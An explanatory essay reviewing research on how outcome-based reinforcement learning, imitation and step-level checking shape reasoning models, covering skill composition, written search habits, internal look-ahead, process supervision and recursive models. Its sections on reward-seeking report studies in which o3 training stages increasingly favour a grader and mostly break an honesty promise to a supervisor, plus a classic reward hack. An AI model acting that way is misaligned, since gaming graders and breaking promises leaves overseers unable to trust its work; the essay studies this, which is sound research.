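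OMEGA, a set of mathematics problems, is a harder test because combining its skills takes more than applying one after another. In an example from *OMEGA* (Sun, Hu and colleagues, 2025), a model is trained to find the greatest common divisor of two whole numbers and the roots of a polynomial. It is then tested on finding the greatest common divisor of x⁵ + x³ − x² − 1 and x⁴ − 3x² − 4, which is x² + 1. To solve this, the model has to extend a method for numbers to polynomials. Sun and colleagues found that outcome training on the separate skills made Qwen models better at harder versions of the same problems, but brought only limited improvement on combinations and little or none on problems that needed an unconventional approach.

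### What differs between the experiments

| Experiment | Earlier practice in combining | Combined problems in outcome training | Effect on combined problems |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yuan and colleagues | None in the experiment | None | Almost none |
| Yuan and colleagues | None in the experiment | Two functions | Large, including on longer chains |
| Cheng and colleagues | Chains within memory or within the prompt | Chains that mix the two | Scores nearly double |
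| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | None in the experiment | Three to five parts | None |
| Krishnamurthy and colleagues | Two-part solutions | Three to five parts | Large |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | No warm-up examples | Four functions | Accuracy stays below 3% |
| *Compositional Self-Improvement* | Worked combined examples | Four functions | A further 10 to 13 points |
| Sun and colleagues | Whatever Qwen learned from text | None | Limited |

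Much of the disagreement comes from how often the model could solve a combined problem when outcome training began, since GRPO can learn from a group of attempts only if at least one succeeds. Yuan and colleagues started with problems that combined two skills. If a model solves 10% of these, about four in five groups of 16 attempts contain a success. Krishnamurthy and colleagues started with problems that combined at least three skills and used groups of eight. If their model solved such a problem once in 1,000 attempts, fewer than one group in 100 would have contained a success. They also used a smaller model, 1,024 problems instead of 50,000, and a penalty for drifting from the starting model, which Yuan and colleagues left out.

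Yuan and colleagues propose another explanation for OMEGA's results. OMEGA's training included no combined problems, so nothing rewarded the model for combining skills. Their own model failed in the same way when they trained it only on single functions. But their string problems state which function to apply to which result, while in OMEGA the model has to work out how the skills fit together. Adding combined problems to the training might therefore help less with OMEGA than it did with strings.

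Wang, Li and colleagues' letter-code experiments look like an exception, because outcome training on single operations was enough to improve performance on chains of up to five operations. Their base models could probably work through a chain already and only needed to do each step more reliably. After training on single functions, by contrast, Llama mostly did not treat the functions as a chain.

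In the successful runs, the model could already combine skills some of the time, from imitation or from its original training, and rewarding correct results made it do so reliably. This took far less search than the final ability might suggest, because rewards for combining pairs of skills also improved longer chains. Someone still had to design problems of the right length, which is hard to do for a research problem because nobody knows in advance which shorter combinations lead to the solution.

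### Which combinations models learn first

He, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Reasoning in Language Models under Reinforcement Learning Post-Training*, compared training on single skills with training on combinations for the same number of steps. Their tasks ask a model to update a data structure, such as a list. Starting from [1, 2, 3], for example, inserting 4 at position 2 gives [1, 2, 4, 3], deleting the item at position 0 gives [2, 4, 3], and inserting 5 at position 1 gives [2, 5, 4, 3]. (Positions count from zero.)

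Outcome training on single operations helped slightly when a task repeated one operation, and little or not at all when insertions and deletions alternated. It helped least when the model had to work through several branches and merge their results, and accuracy on those tasks soon fell to nearly zero as problems grew. Training on combined tasks did much better in all three cases and preserved or improved performance on single operations, though accuracy on the branching tasks still fell sharply with length. A small test with calls to software tools showed the same one-way transfer from combined tasks to single operations.

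He and colleagues prove a bound that helps to explain this. If a model errs with probability ε on the single steps it trained on, its chance of failing a chain of T steps is at most C × ε. C is at least T, and it is larger when training covered the situations that arise along the chain poorly. With an error rate of 1% and 20 steps, the bound can at best guarantee a failure rate of no more than 20%. If one kind of situation is ten times as common in chains as it was in training, C rises to at least 200, which puts the bound above 100% and makes it useless. Transfer from whole chains to single steps is easier, because a model that completes a chain must get the first step right.

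Like Yuan and colleagues, *Composition-RL* (2026) reports that training on short combinations improves performance on longer ones, but it uses existing problems instead of invented functions. It joins two problems so that solving the second requires a value from the first. After training on these pairs, a model with four billion parameters solved 69% of chains of three, compared with 40% after outcome training on the original problems. For a model with 30 billion parameters, accuracy was 78%, compared with 58%. Since the baseline models were trained on the original problems, the improvement came from the pairing.

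Unlike most of these tasks, Countdown doesn't specify what to combine, so it also tests whether a model can choose. In *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, Park, Kaur and Arora (2025) trained Qwen2.5 models on puzzles with three and four numbers. With 32 attempts per puzzle, the models solved about 70% of puzzles with five numbers and just over 40% of those with six.

In another run, Park and colleagues removed every training puzzle that needed the pattern A/B + C or one of its four-number extensions. The model learned to use these patterns anyway. Before training, it could already write them but very rarely did so for a puzzle they would solve, even with 512 times the training budget, so outcome training had mainly taught it when to use them.

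The order of learning depended on the shape of the expression. Models first mastered balanced expressions, which combine two pairs of numbers. They had most trouble when the complicated part came last, as in 8/(3 − 8/3) = 24. Working from left to right, a model has to write "8 divided by" before it writes the bracket, which works only if the bracket comes to 1/3. Among the smallest model's four-number expressions with division as the main operation, 88% were right when they combined two pairs, 77% when the complicated part came first, and 61% when it came last.

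Proofs in Lean show a weaker version of the same pattern. Park and colleagues studied Goedel-Prover-V2, a model trained to write formal proofs, and looked at proof steps that split a goal into two parts. The harder part came second in 35% of the examples the model had imitated, but in 29% of its own proofs after outcome training. They had no copy of the model from just before outcome training, so they can't be sure that the rewards caused the change.

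### Mathematics that AI proved in 2026

Nobody could arrange a sequence of rewarded practice problems leading up to the famous open problems that AI solved in 2026. In December, Anthropic published a five-page paper, signed by its model Claude, that settles the invariant subspace problem. The problem is whether every bounded linear operator on a separable, infinite-dimensional complex Hilbert space maps some closed subspace, other than zero and the whole space, into itself. For square complex matrices with at least two rows, the answer is yes, because every such matrix has an eigenvector, a nonzero vector that it only rescales. Claude's paper constructs an operator with no such subspace, which proves that the answer in this infinite-dimensional case is no.

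In *Has an artificial intelligence solved the invariant subspace problem?* (2026), the mathematics site Matemáticas y sus fronteras reports that an internal model found the proof, Anthropic's researchers confirmed it, and a formal version passed computer proof checkers.

A finished proof does not show how many attempts came before it. The model could have found the argument in one long chain of thought, or Anthropic could have run thousands of attempts and kept the one that passed a check. A company can also try a model on many famous problems and publish only the successes. Without knowing how many attempts were made and how many problems were tried, nobody can infer how much outcome search the proof needed. The model had probably also received outcome training, so the proof does not show what imitation alone could achieve.

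It is also hard to say how new the steps are. Decades ago, Per Enflo and Charles Read built operators without invariant subspaces on other infinite-dimensional spaces, so the general aim was familiar. A proof checker does not measure how far the new construction departs from theirs, because it tests only whether each step follows.

OpenAI's result on matrix multiplication is better evidence against simple recall. Andreas Maier explains in *Matrix Multiplication Has an Exponent of 9/4, OpenAI Claims, and Not 2* (2026) that an AI-generated proof puts the number of operations needed to multiply two very large n-by-n matrices at about n^2.25. Many researchers had expected the exponent to be 2, so the model did not just repeat the expected answer. It may still have used only techniques from its training data.

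Byrnes wrote in July, before either result, that AI proofs use concepts mathematicians already have. If so, the concepts combined in the proofs came from imitation, and the proofs are weak evidence that a model can develop concepts of its own.

The obvious reply is that choosing the combination is the hard part. Mathematicians also knew the concepts, yet the invariant subspace problem stayed open for decades. If a proof needs five of 1,000 known ideas in the right order, there are about 10^15 possible sequences. The small experiments support this reply. The Countdown model could already write the missing patterns, and Krishnamurthy and colleagues' mixed model could already use both methods, but neither could select the pattern or method a problem needed.

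A model that makes such choices badly can still arrive at the same proof as one that makes them well. But as in Byrnes's 20-step problem, a model that is less likely to choose well each time needs many more attempts, and so relies more on outcome search.

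## Do reasoning models search while they think?

A model can also make several attempts within one answer, by trying an approach in its chain of thought, giving it up and trying another. People who say that a reasoning model searches may mean only this. They may instead mean that the network works out future steps internally before it writes anything, or that the model chooses its actions to get a high reward. Evidence for one of these claims is not evidence for the others. For example, a model could write out a convincing search for an answer it already had, and a network could plan several steps ahead without any concept of reward.

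### Search-like habits in written reasoning

In *Cognitive Behaviors that Enable Self-Improving Reasoners*, Gandhi, Chakravarthy and colleagues (2025) looked for four habits in models' written reasoning. Checking means comparing a result with what the problem requires. Backtracking means abandoning a failed approach for another. Sub-goal setting means naming an intermediate target before working on it, and backward chaining means reasoning from the goal back to the starting point. Checking and backtracking are easy to confuse. Under the labelling rules in *Apriel-Reasoner* (2026), noticing a failure counts as checking, and only the change of course that follows counts as backtracking.

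One of Gandhi and colleagues' examples is a Countdown puzzle, which asks for 32 from the numbers 25, 30, 3 and 4. If the solver must use every number exactly once, a chain of thought might go like this:

| Written move | Habit | Result that the move depends on |
|---|---|---|
| 25 + 3 + 4 = 32 | None | Perhaps none, since this is an obvious first try |
| That leaves out 30, so it doesn't count | Checking | The finished attempt |
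| Start again with 30 | Backtracking | The failed check |
| 32 is 8 × 4, so I need 8 from 25, 30 and 3 | Backward chaining, sub-goal setting | The expected effect of getting an 8 |
| 30 − 25 = 5 | None | Unclear |
| 5 + 3 = 8 | None | The target of 8, which 5 × 3 and 5 − 3 would miss |
| 8 × 4 = 32, with all four numbers | Checking | The finished attempt |

Rejecting the first sum, starting again and aiming for an 8 all depend on a result, so they are outcome search on a small scale. The text does not show why the model subtracted 25 from 30. The model may just have tried two numbers that are close together, or it may have already computed that 5 + 3 would make 8. In the second case, that part of the search happened in its activations.

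All these moves are ordinary steps that a model could have learned from people's worked solutions. A model can therefore search by chaining learned steps, so outcome search and step composition overlap here. It still matters where a model gets the habit of searching, and Gandhi and colleagues tested this directly.

Qwen2.5-3B and Llama-3.2-3B received the same outcome training on Countdown, with 250 steps and four attempts per puzzle. Both started out poor at the game, but Qwen reached about 60% accuracy and Llama about 30%. Qwen's answers became much longer around step 30, and its accuracy rose as it checked and backtracked more. Even before training, Qwen had shown all four habits far more often than Llama.

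To test whether the habits caused the difference, the team had Claude 3.5 Sonnet write Countdown solutions that displayed them, then trained Llama to imitate these solutions before outcome training. Llama then matched or exceeded Qwen. When the examples instead contained blank reasoning, or meaningless filler of the same length, Llama scored 30% to 35%, so longer answers alone were not enough. Examples with the right habits but wrong answers worked as well as correct ones. Llama also reached Qwen's level after further training on ordinary web pages about mathematics, selected and adapted to emphasize the habits.

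This is good evidence that a model can learn to search by imitation and that outcome training then makes use of the habit, but it comes from one kind of puzzle and two small models. DeepSeek-R1-Zero learned to check its work without being given examples to imitate, although its base model had presumably been trained on plenty of text in which people check their work.

Rewards changed how the models used the habits. After Llama had learned all four, outcome training strengthened checking and backtracking and weakened the other two. Late in its own training, Qwen stopped writing remarks such as "8*35 is 280 which is too high" and just listed attempts until one worked. Counting only explicit remarks would have made it look as if Qwen was checking less, though it was still comparing each attempt with the target.

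### How thorough the written search is

A good search program keeps track of what it has tried. In *Reasoning LLMs are Wandering Solution Explorers*, Lu, Xu and Kankanhalli (2025) argue that reasoning models do this badly. They call an exploration systematic if it makes only legal moves, reaches a solution, and takes only steps that help find a solution or rule out an alternative. To check this automatically, they had models write their reasoning in a fixed format on eight tasks with known procedures.

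One of these tasks is the 24 Game, in which the player must make 24 from four numbers. Given 12, 13, 2 and 8, Claude Sonnet 3.7 kept returning to 12 + 13 − 8 + 2, which is 19, before it gave a correct answer, 8 × (13 − 12 + 2). QwQ-32B, a reasoning model from Alibaba, repeated one loop 90 times until it ran out of tokens. Monte Carlo tree search avoids such repetition by counting its visits to each step. A reasoning model's only record of its earlier attempts is its own text, and Gu and colleagues found that the presence of those attempts can itself lead the model to repeat them.

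Lu and colleagues also explain why careless searching can go unnoticed. Suppose a solver must make d two-way choices in a row to reach one of m solutions, and at each choice it remembers to explore the branch it needs with probability q. Its chance of finding at least one solution is

1 − (1 − q^(d−1))^m

With ten solutions and q = 0.95, the solver succeeds more than 99.9% of the time on problems with 10 choices, but only 57% of the time with 50 choices and 6% with 100. A test made up of short problems would make it look almost perfect. (The formula treats the routes to different solutions as independent, although real routes often share their first choices.)

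By the same formula, the problem can shrink quickly as q rises. At q = 0.99, the solver succeeds 99% of the time even with 100 choices. The models in these examples date from early 2025, so their lapses are a poor guide to what later models can do. But the examples suggest that models with strong results were not getting them through thorough search. Sonnet found its answer after a disorderly series of attempts, so its success probably came more from proposing good candidates than from covering the possibilities.

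### Looking ahead inside a chess network

The best-studied case of look-ahead inside a neural network is Leela Chess Zero, an open-source chess program modelled on AlphaZero. It normally combines its network with tree search, but the network can also choose a move by itself in a single pass. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) examined whether the network considers later moves when it plays without search.

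They first trained a probe, a simple model for reading information from a network's activations. In positions where Leela found a single best line of play, the probe predicted the best move two turns ahead with 92% accuracy. A probe shows only that the information is present, so the team also used activation patching, which replaces some activations with those from a different input and measures the effect on the network's output. Activations on the squares involved in future moves had an unusually large effect on the choice of the current move. The team also found parts of the network that carried information from the squares of later moves to those of earlier ones.

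Jenner and colleagues chose tactical puzzles that are hard to judge without considering future moves, so their results do not show how often Leela looks ahead in ordinary play. In *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, Cruz (2025) found that the network can process information about positions up to seven moves ahead and considers more than one line of play, but that its look-ahead varies a great deal between positions.

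Look-ahead also does not always determine the move. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) repeats Jenner and colleagues' tests on "forgotten" puzzles, in which the right move keeps only some of its probability in the network's output. It attributes these failures to learned priors (the network's general preferences about moves) overriding what look-ahead found.

Leela's network learned largely by predicting the moves that a tree search had chosen, so its look-ahead is at least partly learned from that search. Yudkowsky and Christiano both accepted a similar account of AlphaGo.

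### Planned rhymes in language models

Anthropic's *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025) describes similar planning in Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers asked the model to complete a rhyming couplet whose first line ended in "grab it". At the line break, before the model wrote the second line, features for possible rhymes such as "rabbit" and "habit" were already active. When the researchers suppressed the "rabbit" feature, the model ended the line with "habit" instead. When they added a feature for "green", it wrote a different line that led up to that word. Both interventions worked only at the line break.

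Much like the poet in Ngo's example, the model picks a destination and then writes towards it. This is a form of backward chaining that leaves no trace in the text.

*What's the plan?* (2026) later tested for such planning in 23 open models with between one and 32 billion parameters, using rhymes and questions with a one-word answer. If the answer is going to be "elephant", for example, the model has to write "an" first. Steering the models' activations towards a different rhyme or answer changed both the final word and the words leading up to it.

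Ma and Rui (2026) reached a more cautious conclusion in *Where's the Plan?*, which tested models from the Qwen3, Gemma-3 and Llama-3 families. A probe could read the coming rhyme at the line break in all three families, and more easily in larger models. But activation patching showed that only the largest Gemma model (27 billion parameters) relied on the information stored there. Differences in method may explain some of the disagreement. Steering adds a signal that can be stronger than anything the model normally produces, so it can show that a model can follow a plan without showing that it usually makes one.

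None of this planning requires outcome training. Poets choose rhymes in advance, so a model predicts their next word better if it anticipates the rhyme too. *What's the plan?* likewise presents planning as emerging in models trained to predict the next token. To show that outcome training adds to it, researchers would have to compare the same model's look-ahead before and after that training. The rhyme experiments also cover only a few words of text, so they don't show how much a reasoning model plans internally while it works on a long proof.

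### Whether models aim at the reward

A model that looks ahead might be aiming at a rhyme, a checkmate or a high score from the program that grades its work. Aiming at a high score is called reward-seeking, and it is the closest of the three to what Yudkowsky feared. A reward-seeking model forms beliefs about what its grader will reward and acts on them.

Meinke (2026), in *Alex Meinke's Shortform*, distinguishes reward-seeking from reward hacking, in which a model gets a high reward through actions its designers did not intend. In a well-known example, a program in a boat-racing game collected points by spinning in circles. It was not reward-seeking, because it had no concept of a reward. Conversely, a model might notice that it could cheat on some software tests but write honest code because it expects the grader to catch cheating. This model is reward-seeking, although it behaves as its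 designers intended.

Observation alone therefore can't settle whether a model is reward-seeking. Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates*, changed models' beliefs about the grader and measured how their behaviour changed. In a typical test, they trained one copy of a model on thousands of invented documents, such as memos and news articles, in which the grader favours one style of code and users favour another. They trained a second copy on documents with the preferences reversed. If each copy tends to write in the style it believes the grader prefers, the model is putting the grader's preferences above the users'.

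The documents described only what people and graders wanted, never how AI models behaved, so the model had no behaviour to imitate. They also had to describe a conflict between the two parties, because in early trials with documents about only one party's preferences, models assumed that the others wanted the same thing. Højmark and colleagues checked the method on three versions of GPT-OSS-120B, which they had trained to please the grader, users and OpenAI's leadership respectively. On short Python tasks, the method correctly identified whom each version had learned to please.

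They then applied the method to saved stages of an OpenAI o3 training run that included no safety training. On average across 14 coding tests, later stages favored the grader more in conflicts that involved it, while results for other conflicts changed little. The strength of the trend varied between tests.

In another test, the model had promised a supervisor that it would be honest, but could complete its task only by breaking that promise. One copy's documents described a grader that rewarded task completion and OpenAI leadership that wanted honesty, while the other copy's documents described the reverse. The table shows how often each copy broke its promise.

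| Stage of o3's training | Grader rewards task completion | Grader rewards honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 40% | 24% |
| Late | 87% | 9% |

Believing that the grader rewarded task completion about doubled the odds of a broken promise at the early stage and multiplied them by almost 70 at the late stage. The late model had broken its promise at roughly the 87% rate before it saw any documents, so the largest change came from learning that the grader valued honesty. Some of that drop may have come simply from the documents mentioning honesty, since both versions reduced promise-breaking at the early stage.

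These models had never received a reward under the rules the documents described. They learned from text what the grader would reward and changed their behaviour to match. Reading a document would not have changed a stored reflex like that of Yudkowsky's cat. The late o3 model was choosing its action by the verdict it expected from the grader, which is outcome search in the running model, though it may have involved only two options.

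The result is much weaker evidence about where the model's ability comes from, because preferring the grader's style of code does not help a model solve harder problems. The closest thing to a test is an Anthropic finding, cited by Højmark and colleagues, that steering Claude Fable 5 away from its internal representation of the grader changed its behaviour and lowered its reward in training. Some of its reward therefore depended on that representation, but a model can lose reward because it solves fewer problems or because it is worse at meeting the grader's preferences. Scoring the same work with a separate set of tests would help distinguish these explanations.

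### Why reward-seeking might spread

The usual argument is that rewarding outcomes strengthens whatever reasoning tends to achieve them. A discussion of *Selective learning applied to motivations during on-policy RL, such as Inoculation Prompting* includes this argument and the reply that developers could also make the reward depend on how the model reached its result.

Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026), written with researchers from OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research, tries to quantify such arguments. Its central quantity is the change in how often a model shows a trait as training goes on. The framework, Trait Selection Decomposition, breaks this change down into the training pressures behind it.

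A simple version of the idea comes from the Price equation, which biologists use to describe evolution and which *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training* (2026) applies to language models. Suppose training keeps only successful attempts and makes the model imitate them. The change in a trait's rate is then

covariance of trait and reward / average reward

The covariance is positive if attempts with the trait succeed more often than those without it. For example, if 20% of attempts mention the grader, and these succeed 60% of the time compared with 40% for the rest, the average reward is 0.44 and the covariance is 0.032. The trait's rate therefore rises by about 7 points, to 27%. The full equation has a second term for changes not due to this selection.

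A trait can become more common in training without causing success. In one of the paper's simulations, the reward depended on a hidden quality of each action, and traits that merely tended to accompany that quality became more common. A model could therefore come to mention its grader more often because its careful attempts happen to include such mentions. Changing the model's belief and watching its behaviour, as Højmark and colleagues do, thus gives better evidence than counting mentions.

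Apollo Research and its coauthors predict that with a fixed amount of computation, more varied training favours strategies that work across many tasks, such as seeking reward. *Physics of RL* reaches a similar conclusion with a simple mathematical model. If a developer uses 100,000 training updates on ten kinds of task, strategies specific to one kind get 10,000 updates each. With 1,000 kinds of task, they get 100 each, while a strategy that helps on every task gets all 100,000. In the model, enough variety allows reward-seeking to become dominant even if it is very rare at the start. Variety should also strengthen harmless general skills, such as careful arithmetic, for the same reason. It favours reward-seeking in particular only when thinking about the grader earns reward that doing the task well does not.

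The trend in o3 may also not hold for other models. In December, vigji tried to reproduce it with Olmo 3, an open model with published versions from before and after outcome training, and did not find it (*Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?*, 2026). This was a short project for a training course, so it is weaker evidence than the original study. If Olmo's outcome training was shorter or less varied than o3's, the prediction about variety could explain the difference. To test this directly, researchers could give copies of one model the same amount of outcome training on few or many kinds of task, then measure how far each copy sides with its grader.

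## How far do small checked steps get without selection on final results?

Judging a model's steps instead of its results reduces the incentive to produce results that please the grader. Iterated amplification also relies on judging steps, so the most direct test of its claim about ability is to build systems from small steps and see which tasks they can complete.

### Judging the steps or the result

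In *Supervise Process, not Outcomes*, Ought uses the term factored cognition for breaking a long task into short ones that each make sense independently. Its example is a literature review on whether iron supplements would help someone. The reviewer clarifies the question, searches for papers, and checks whether each one reports a randomized trial in a similar population with an acceptable risk of bias. The reviewer then drops the papers that fail and summarizes the rest. A person can demonstrate or check each step without waiting to find out whether the supplements worked.

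Ought also described the main threat to this approach, which is that developers can almost always do better on any single measure by training the whole system end to end on it. In vision and language research, end-to-end training replaced the structured systems that came first.

*Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) compared versions of a 70-billion-parameter DeepMind model on GSM8K's school word problems. One version learned from its own solutions that had reached the right answer, and another imitated solutions written by people. Each version then produced 96 solutions per problem, and a vote or a learned scorer picked one. People also checked samples of the solutions with right answers for mistakes in the reasoning.

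| Training | How one of 96 solutions was picked | Wrong answers | Right answers with flawed reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Own solutions with right answers | Vote | 23.5% | 19.8% |
| Human solutions | Vote | 22.3% | 11.4% |
| Own solutions with right answers | Scorer trained on final answers | 16.6% | 12.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on final answers | 14.8% | 4.4% |
| Human solutions | Scorer trained on steps | 14.1% | 3.5% |

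Learning from steps thus did not reduce accuracy and seems to have made the reasoning sounder, although the readers often disagreed about what counted as a mistake. Surprisingly, the scores from the scorer trained only on final answers matched people's judgements of the steps more closely than they matched the answers it had learned from. On problems this simple, a model can apparently learn what a good step looks like from results alone.

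Uesato and colleagues also trained a version of the model by selecting one step at a time. The model wrote 96 candidates for each step, continued from the one with the highest step score, and then learned to imitate the resulting solutions. Its final error rate was 12.9%, almost the same as the 12.7% of a version that selected whole solutions using the scorer trained on answers. Final answers still had some influence on the step-by-step version, because its step scorer began as a copy of the scorer trained on answers and the people who labelled the steps could see a correct solution.

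*Let's Verify Step by Step* (Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2023) found a clearer advantage for checking steps in competition mathematics. People labelled 800,000 steps in 75,000 solutions by a model based on GPT-4, and a scorer trained on those labels picked right answers to 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from more recent science and mathematics exams, with 100 solutions to each, it picked right answers to 72.9%, compared with 63.8% for a scorer trained on final answers and 61.3% for a majority vote.

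OpenAI's *Improving mathematical reasoning with process supervision* (2023) says process supervision has a "negative alignment tax", meaning that the safer method also performed better, at least in mathematics. But the labels trained only the scorer, not the model that wrote the solutions. Lightman and colleagues also used final answers to choose what people labelled, mostly showing them convincing solutions that ended in wrong answers.

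Steps are harder to judge outside mathematics. According to *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026), it's often unclear whether a single action by an AI agent is correct, so developers have to estimate this from the final result. *TRCA* (2026) reports that automatic step labels often come from finishing the task many times from the same point, or from tree search. Training on such labels brings back selection on final results, as it did with rStar-Math's step scorer.

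Step scores are also hard to separate from final results for a mathematical reason. *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) shows that maximizing the total step score leads to the best final result only if that total ranks the same actions highest as the final result would. A score based only on the latest event can fail this condition, because earlier evidence may change which action is best. Whoever designs the step scores must therefore already know a good deal about which steps lead to success.

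### How errors build up

A long chain needs very reliable steps, even when every step is easy. If a model gets each step right 99.9% of the time, it completes 1,000 steps without an error only about 37% of the time (0.999^1000). Now suppose it tries each step three times and takes the majority answer. A step then fails only if at least two tries are wrong, which happens about three times in a million, and the whole chain succeeds about 99.7% of the time.

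| Tries per step | Success over 1,000 steps | Success over 1,000,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 37% | Practically zero |
| Majority of 3 | 99.7% | 5% |
| Majority of 5 | 99.999% | 99% |

These figures assume the errors are independent. Suppose one step in 10,000 is confusing enough that the model usually gets it wrong in the same way, so voting fails. A chain of 1,000 steps would contain at least one such step about 10% of the time, and a chain of a million steps would contain about 100 of them.

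### A million moves without an error

In *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025) tested voting on a chain of this length. Their system, MAKER, solved the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle in which a player moves a stack of disks between three pegs, one disk at a time, never placing a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 2^20 − 1 (1,048,575) moves. Reasoning models at the time usually failed beyond five or six disks when they had to write out the whole solution.

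MAKER used a separate model call for each move. The call received the rules, the strategy, the previous move and the positions of the disks, and returned the next move and the new positions. MAKER kept drawing answers until one was k votes ahead of every other. If the model is right with probability p and all its errors are the same, the right answer wins with probability

1 / (1 + ((1 − p)/p)^k)

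With an error rate of one in 1,000, requiring a two-vote lead before each move would get every move right about 35% of the time, and requiring a three-vote lead would do so about 99.9% of the time. Meyerson and colleagues required a three-vote lead and completed the puzzle without error.

MAKER also discarded answers that were badly formatted or longer than 750 tokens. Answers of more than about 700 tokens were wrong about 10% of the time, usually because the reasoning had become muddled and contradictory. Discarding such answers helped mainly by reducing repeated mistakes on the same move.

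One move still needed 18 votes to settle because the model repeatedly mistook the bottom disk of a peg for the top one and proposed the same illegal move. But the wrong answers differed on where the moved disk ended up, which split their votes and made it easier for the right answer to win.

The run took more than three million model calls. In theory, the cost grows in proportion to s ln s for s steps, so 30 disks would cost roughly 1,500 times as much as 20. The result depends on small steps. Assigning 10,000 moves to each call would, by the same theory, make the puzzle more than 10,000 times as expensive at an error rate of one in 1,000, because two long answers would almost never match.

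The model was GPT-4.1 mini, a small non-reasoning model from OpenAI, though OpenAI may still have used some reinforcement learning to train it. Meyerson and colleagues chose it by comparing several models' answers with the known correct moves. It had the lowest expected cost of the commercial models, saving thousands of dollars compared with the others. While running, MAKER checked only for agreement and format, never whether a move was correct.

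The researchers put the strategy in every prompt, so MAKER did not have to find it. The strategy was to move the smallest disk one peg clockwise if the last move did not involve it, and otherwise to make the only legal move that did not involve it. Language models often suggest this strategy themselves, and a short computer program can carry it out. The result is strong evidence that small steps can add up to a very long piece of work, but it provides little evidence about how a system would discover what the steps should be.

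In a smaller experiment, GPT-4.1 mini also chose the steps. In separate calls, it proposed ways to split a multiplication into two simpler problems and combine the results, and voted on the proposals. The system repeated this up to a fixed depth, then solved the pieces by vote. With enough votes, it solved every test problem with two five-digit numbers and 95% of those with six-digit numbers. The model found the split without checking any result, but it had probably seen many examples, because schools teach ways to split multiplication.

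### When the model chooses the pieces

A recursive language model has more control over how it splits a task. *Recursive Language Models* (Zhang, Kraska and Khattab, 2025) stores a long input outside the model, as a variable in a Python environment. The main model receives only basic facts about the input, such as its length. It writes code to inspect parts of the input, calls a language model on the parts it selects, and combines the answers. These calls go to an ordinary model when there is one level of recursion, but with more levels, the called models can split their own parts further.

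Zhang, Kraska and Khattab used GPT-5 as the main model, which could call the smaller GPT-5 mini. They compared this system with plain GPT-5, with other agent programs built around GPT-5, and with a version that could write code but not call other models. The CodeQA benchmark has questions about large collections of code, and BrowseComp-Plus has questions that require information from several of 1,000 documents. OOLONG requires judging nearly every line of a long text, and OOLONG-Pairs requires comparing nearly every pair of entries.

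| Test | GPT-5 alone | Best other GPT-5 agent | Code only | One level of recursion | Three levels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CodeQA | 24.0 | 64.0 | 58.0 | 62.0 | 58.0 |
| BrowseComp-Plus | 0.0 | 94.0 | 88.0 | 91.3 | 92.0 |
| OOLONG | 44.0 | 52.0 | 36.0 | 56.0 | 58.0 |
| OOLONG-Pairs | 0.1 | 28.4 | 43.9 | 58.0 | 76.0 |

On the first two tests, most of the improvement came from keeping the long input outside the model, and another agent program did slightly better than recursion. Calling other models helped much more on the OOLONG tests, where it added 20 and 14 points to the code-only scores. Those tests are easy to split into parts because a model can judge each line without knowing much about the rest.

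Recursion also caused new failures. When Qwen3-Coder, an open model from Alibaba, was the main model, a second level of recursion lowered its OOLONG score from 48 to 26. The model often made programming errors, and extra levels of recursion spread them. Without a warning in its instructions, it also made thousands of calls for basic tasks. *Think, But Don't Overthink* (2026), a reproduction with models from DeepSeek and Moonshot AI, also reports redundant calls, along with broken formatting and very high token use.

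The most informative test used LongCoT-mini, a set of long problems made of interdependent subproblems. The researchers ran GPT-5.2 on its own, as a recursive model that chose how to split the problems, and as a recursive model given hints on how to split them.

| Subject | GPT-5.2 alone | Recursive, own split | Recursive, with hints |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | 36.6% | 93.0% | 99.0% |
| Logic | 53.6% | 86.7% | 99.0% |
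| Chemistry | 37.0% | 50.0% | 52.0% |
| Computer science | 40.4% | 11.0% | 46.0% |
| Mathematics | 26.0% | 5.6% | 32.0% |

In mathematics and computer science, GPT-5.2 did much worse when it split the problems itself than when it didn't split them. With the hints, it did slightly better than without splitting, so it could solve many of the pieces but had trouble finding or managing the split. GPT-5 and GPT-5.2 are also reasoning models that had learned from rewards for outcomes before anyone built a recursive system around them, so even their good splits may partly result from that training.

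### Training a model to split tasks

If a model splits tasks badly, developers can train it to do better. Zhang, Chakraborty and Khattab (2026) did this with outcome training in *Language model harnesses can be Compositional Generalizers*. (A harness is the software around a model that controls what it sees and which tools it can use.) They used GRPO to train a 30-billion-parameter Qwen3 model on short tasks, then tested it on tasks 2 to 64 times as long. They trained only the main model's decisions about how to split the task, and the calls relied on abilities the model already had.

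The recursive model's scores on long tasks rose along with its scores on short ones. Without a harness, the same model often learned the short tasks faster but improved less on the long ones. Simpler harnesses that only let the model write code did well when a program could solve the whole task. When the pieces required judgement, as in OOLONG, the model needed to call other models. A way of splitting tasks learned in one subject could help in another. For example, one learned by ranking documents by writing style could help with ranking mathematics problems.

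The benefits were smaller on eight harder and more varied tests. The table gives average scores for the Qwen3 model and the stronger Qwen3.8-27B.

| Version | Qwen3-30B | Qwen3.8-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Model alone | 22.6 | 30.5 |
| Recursive, no further training | 15.3 | 46.1 |
| Recursive, outcome training on short tasks | 22.3 | 48.5 |
| Recursive, outcome training on synthetic tasks | 25.0 | 52.9 |
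| Recursive, imitation of selected solutions | – | 58.5 |

Splitting tasks made the weaker model worse, and outcome training on short tasks only brought it back to about its original score. The stronger model gained nearly 16 points from splitting before any further training, so a model evidently has to be fairly capable to benefit.

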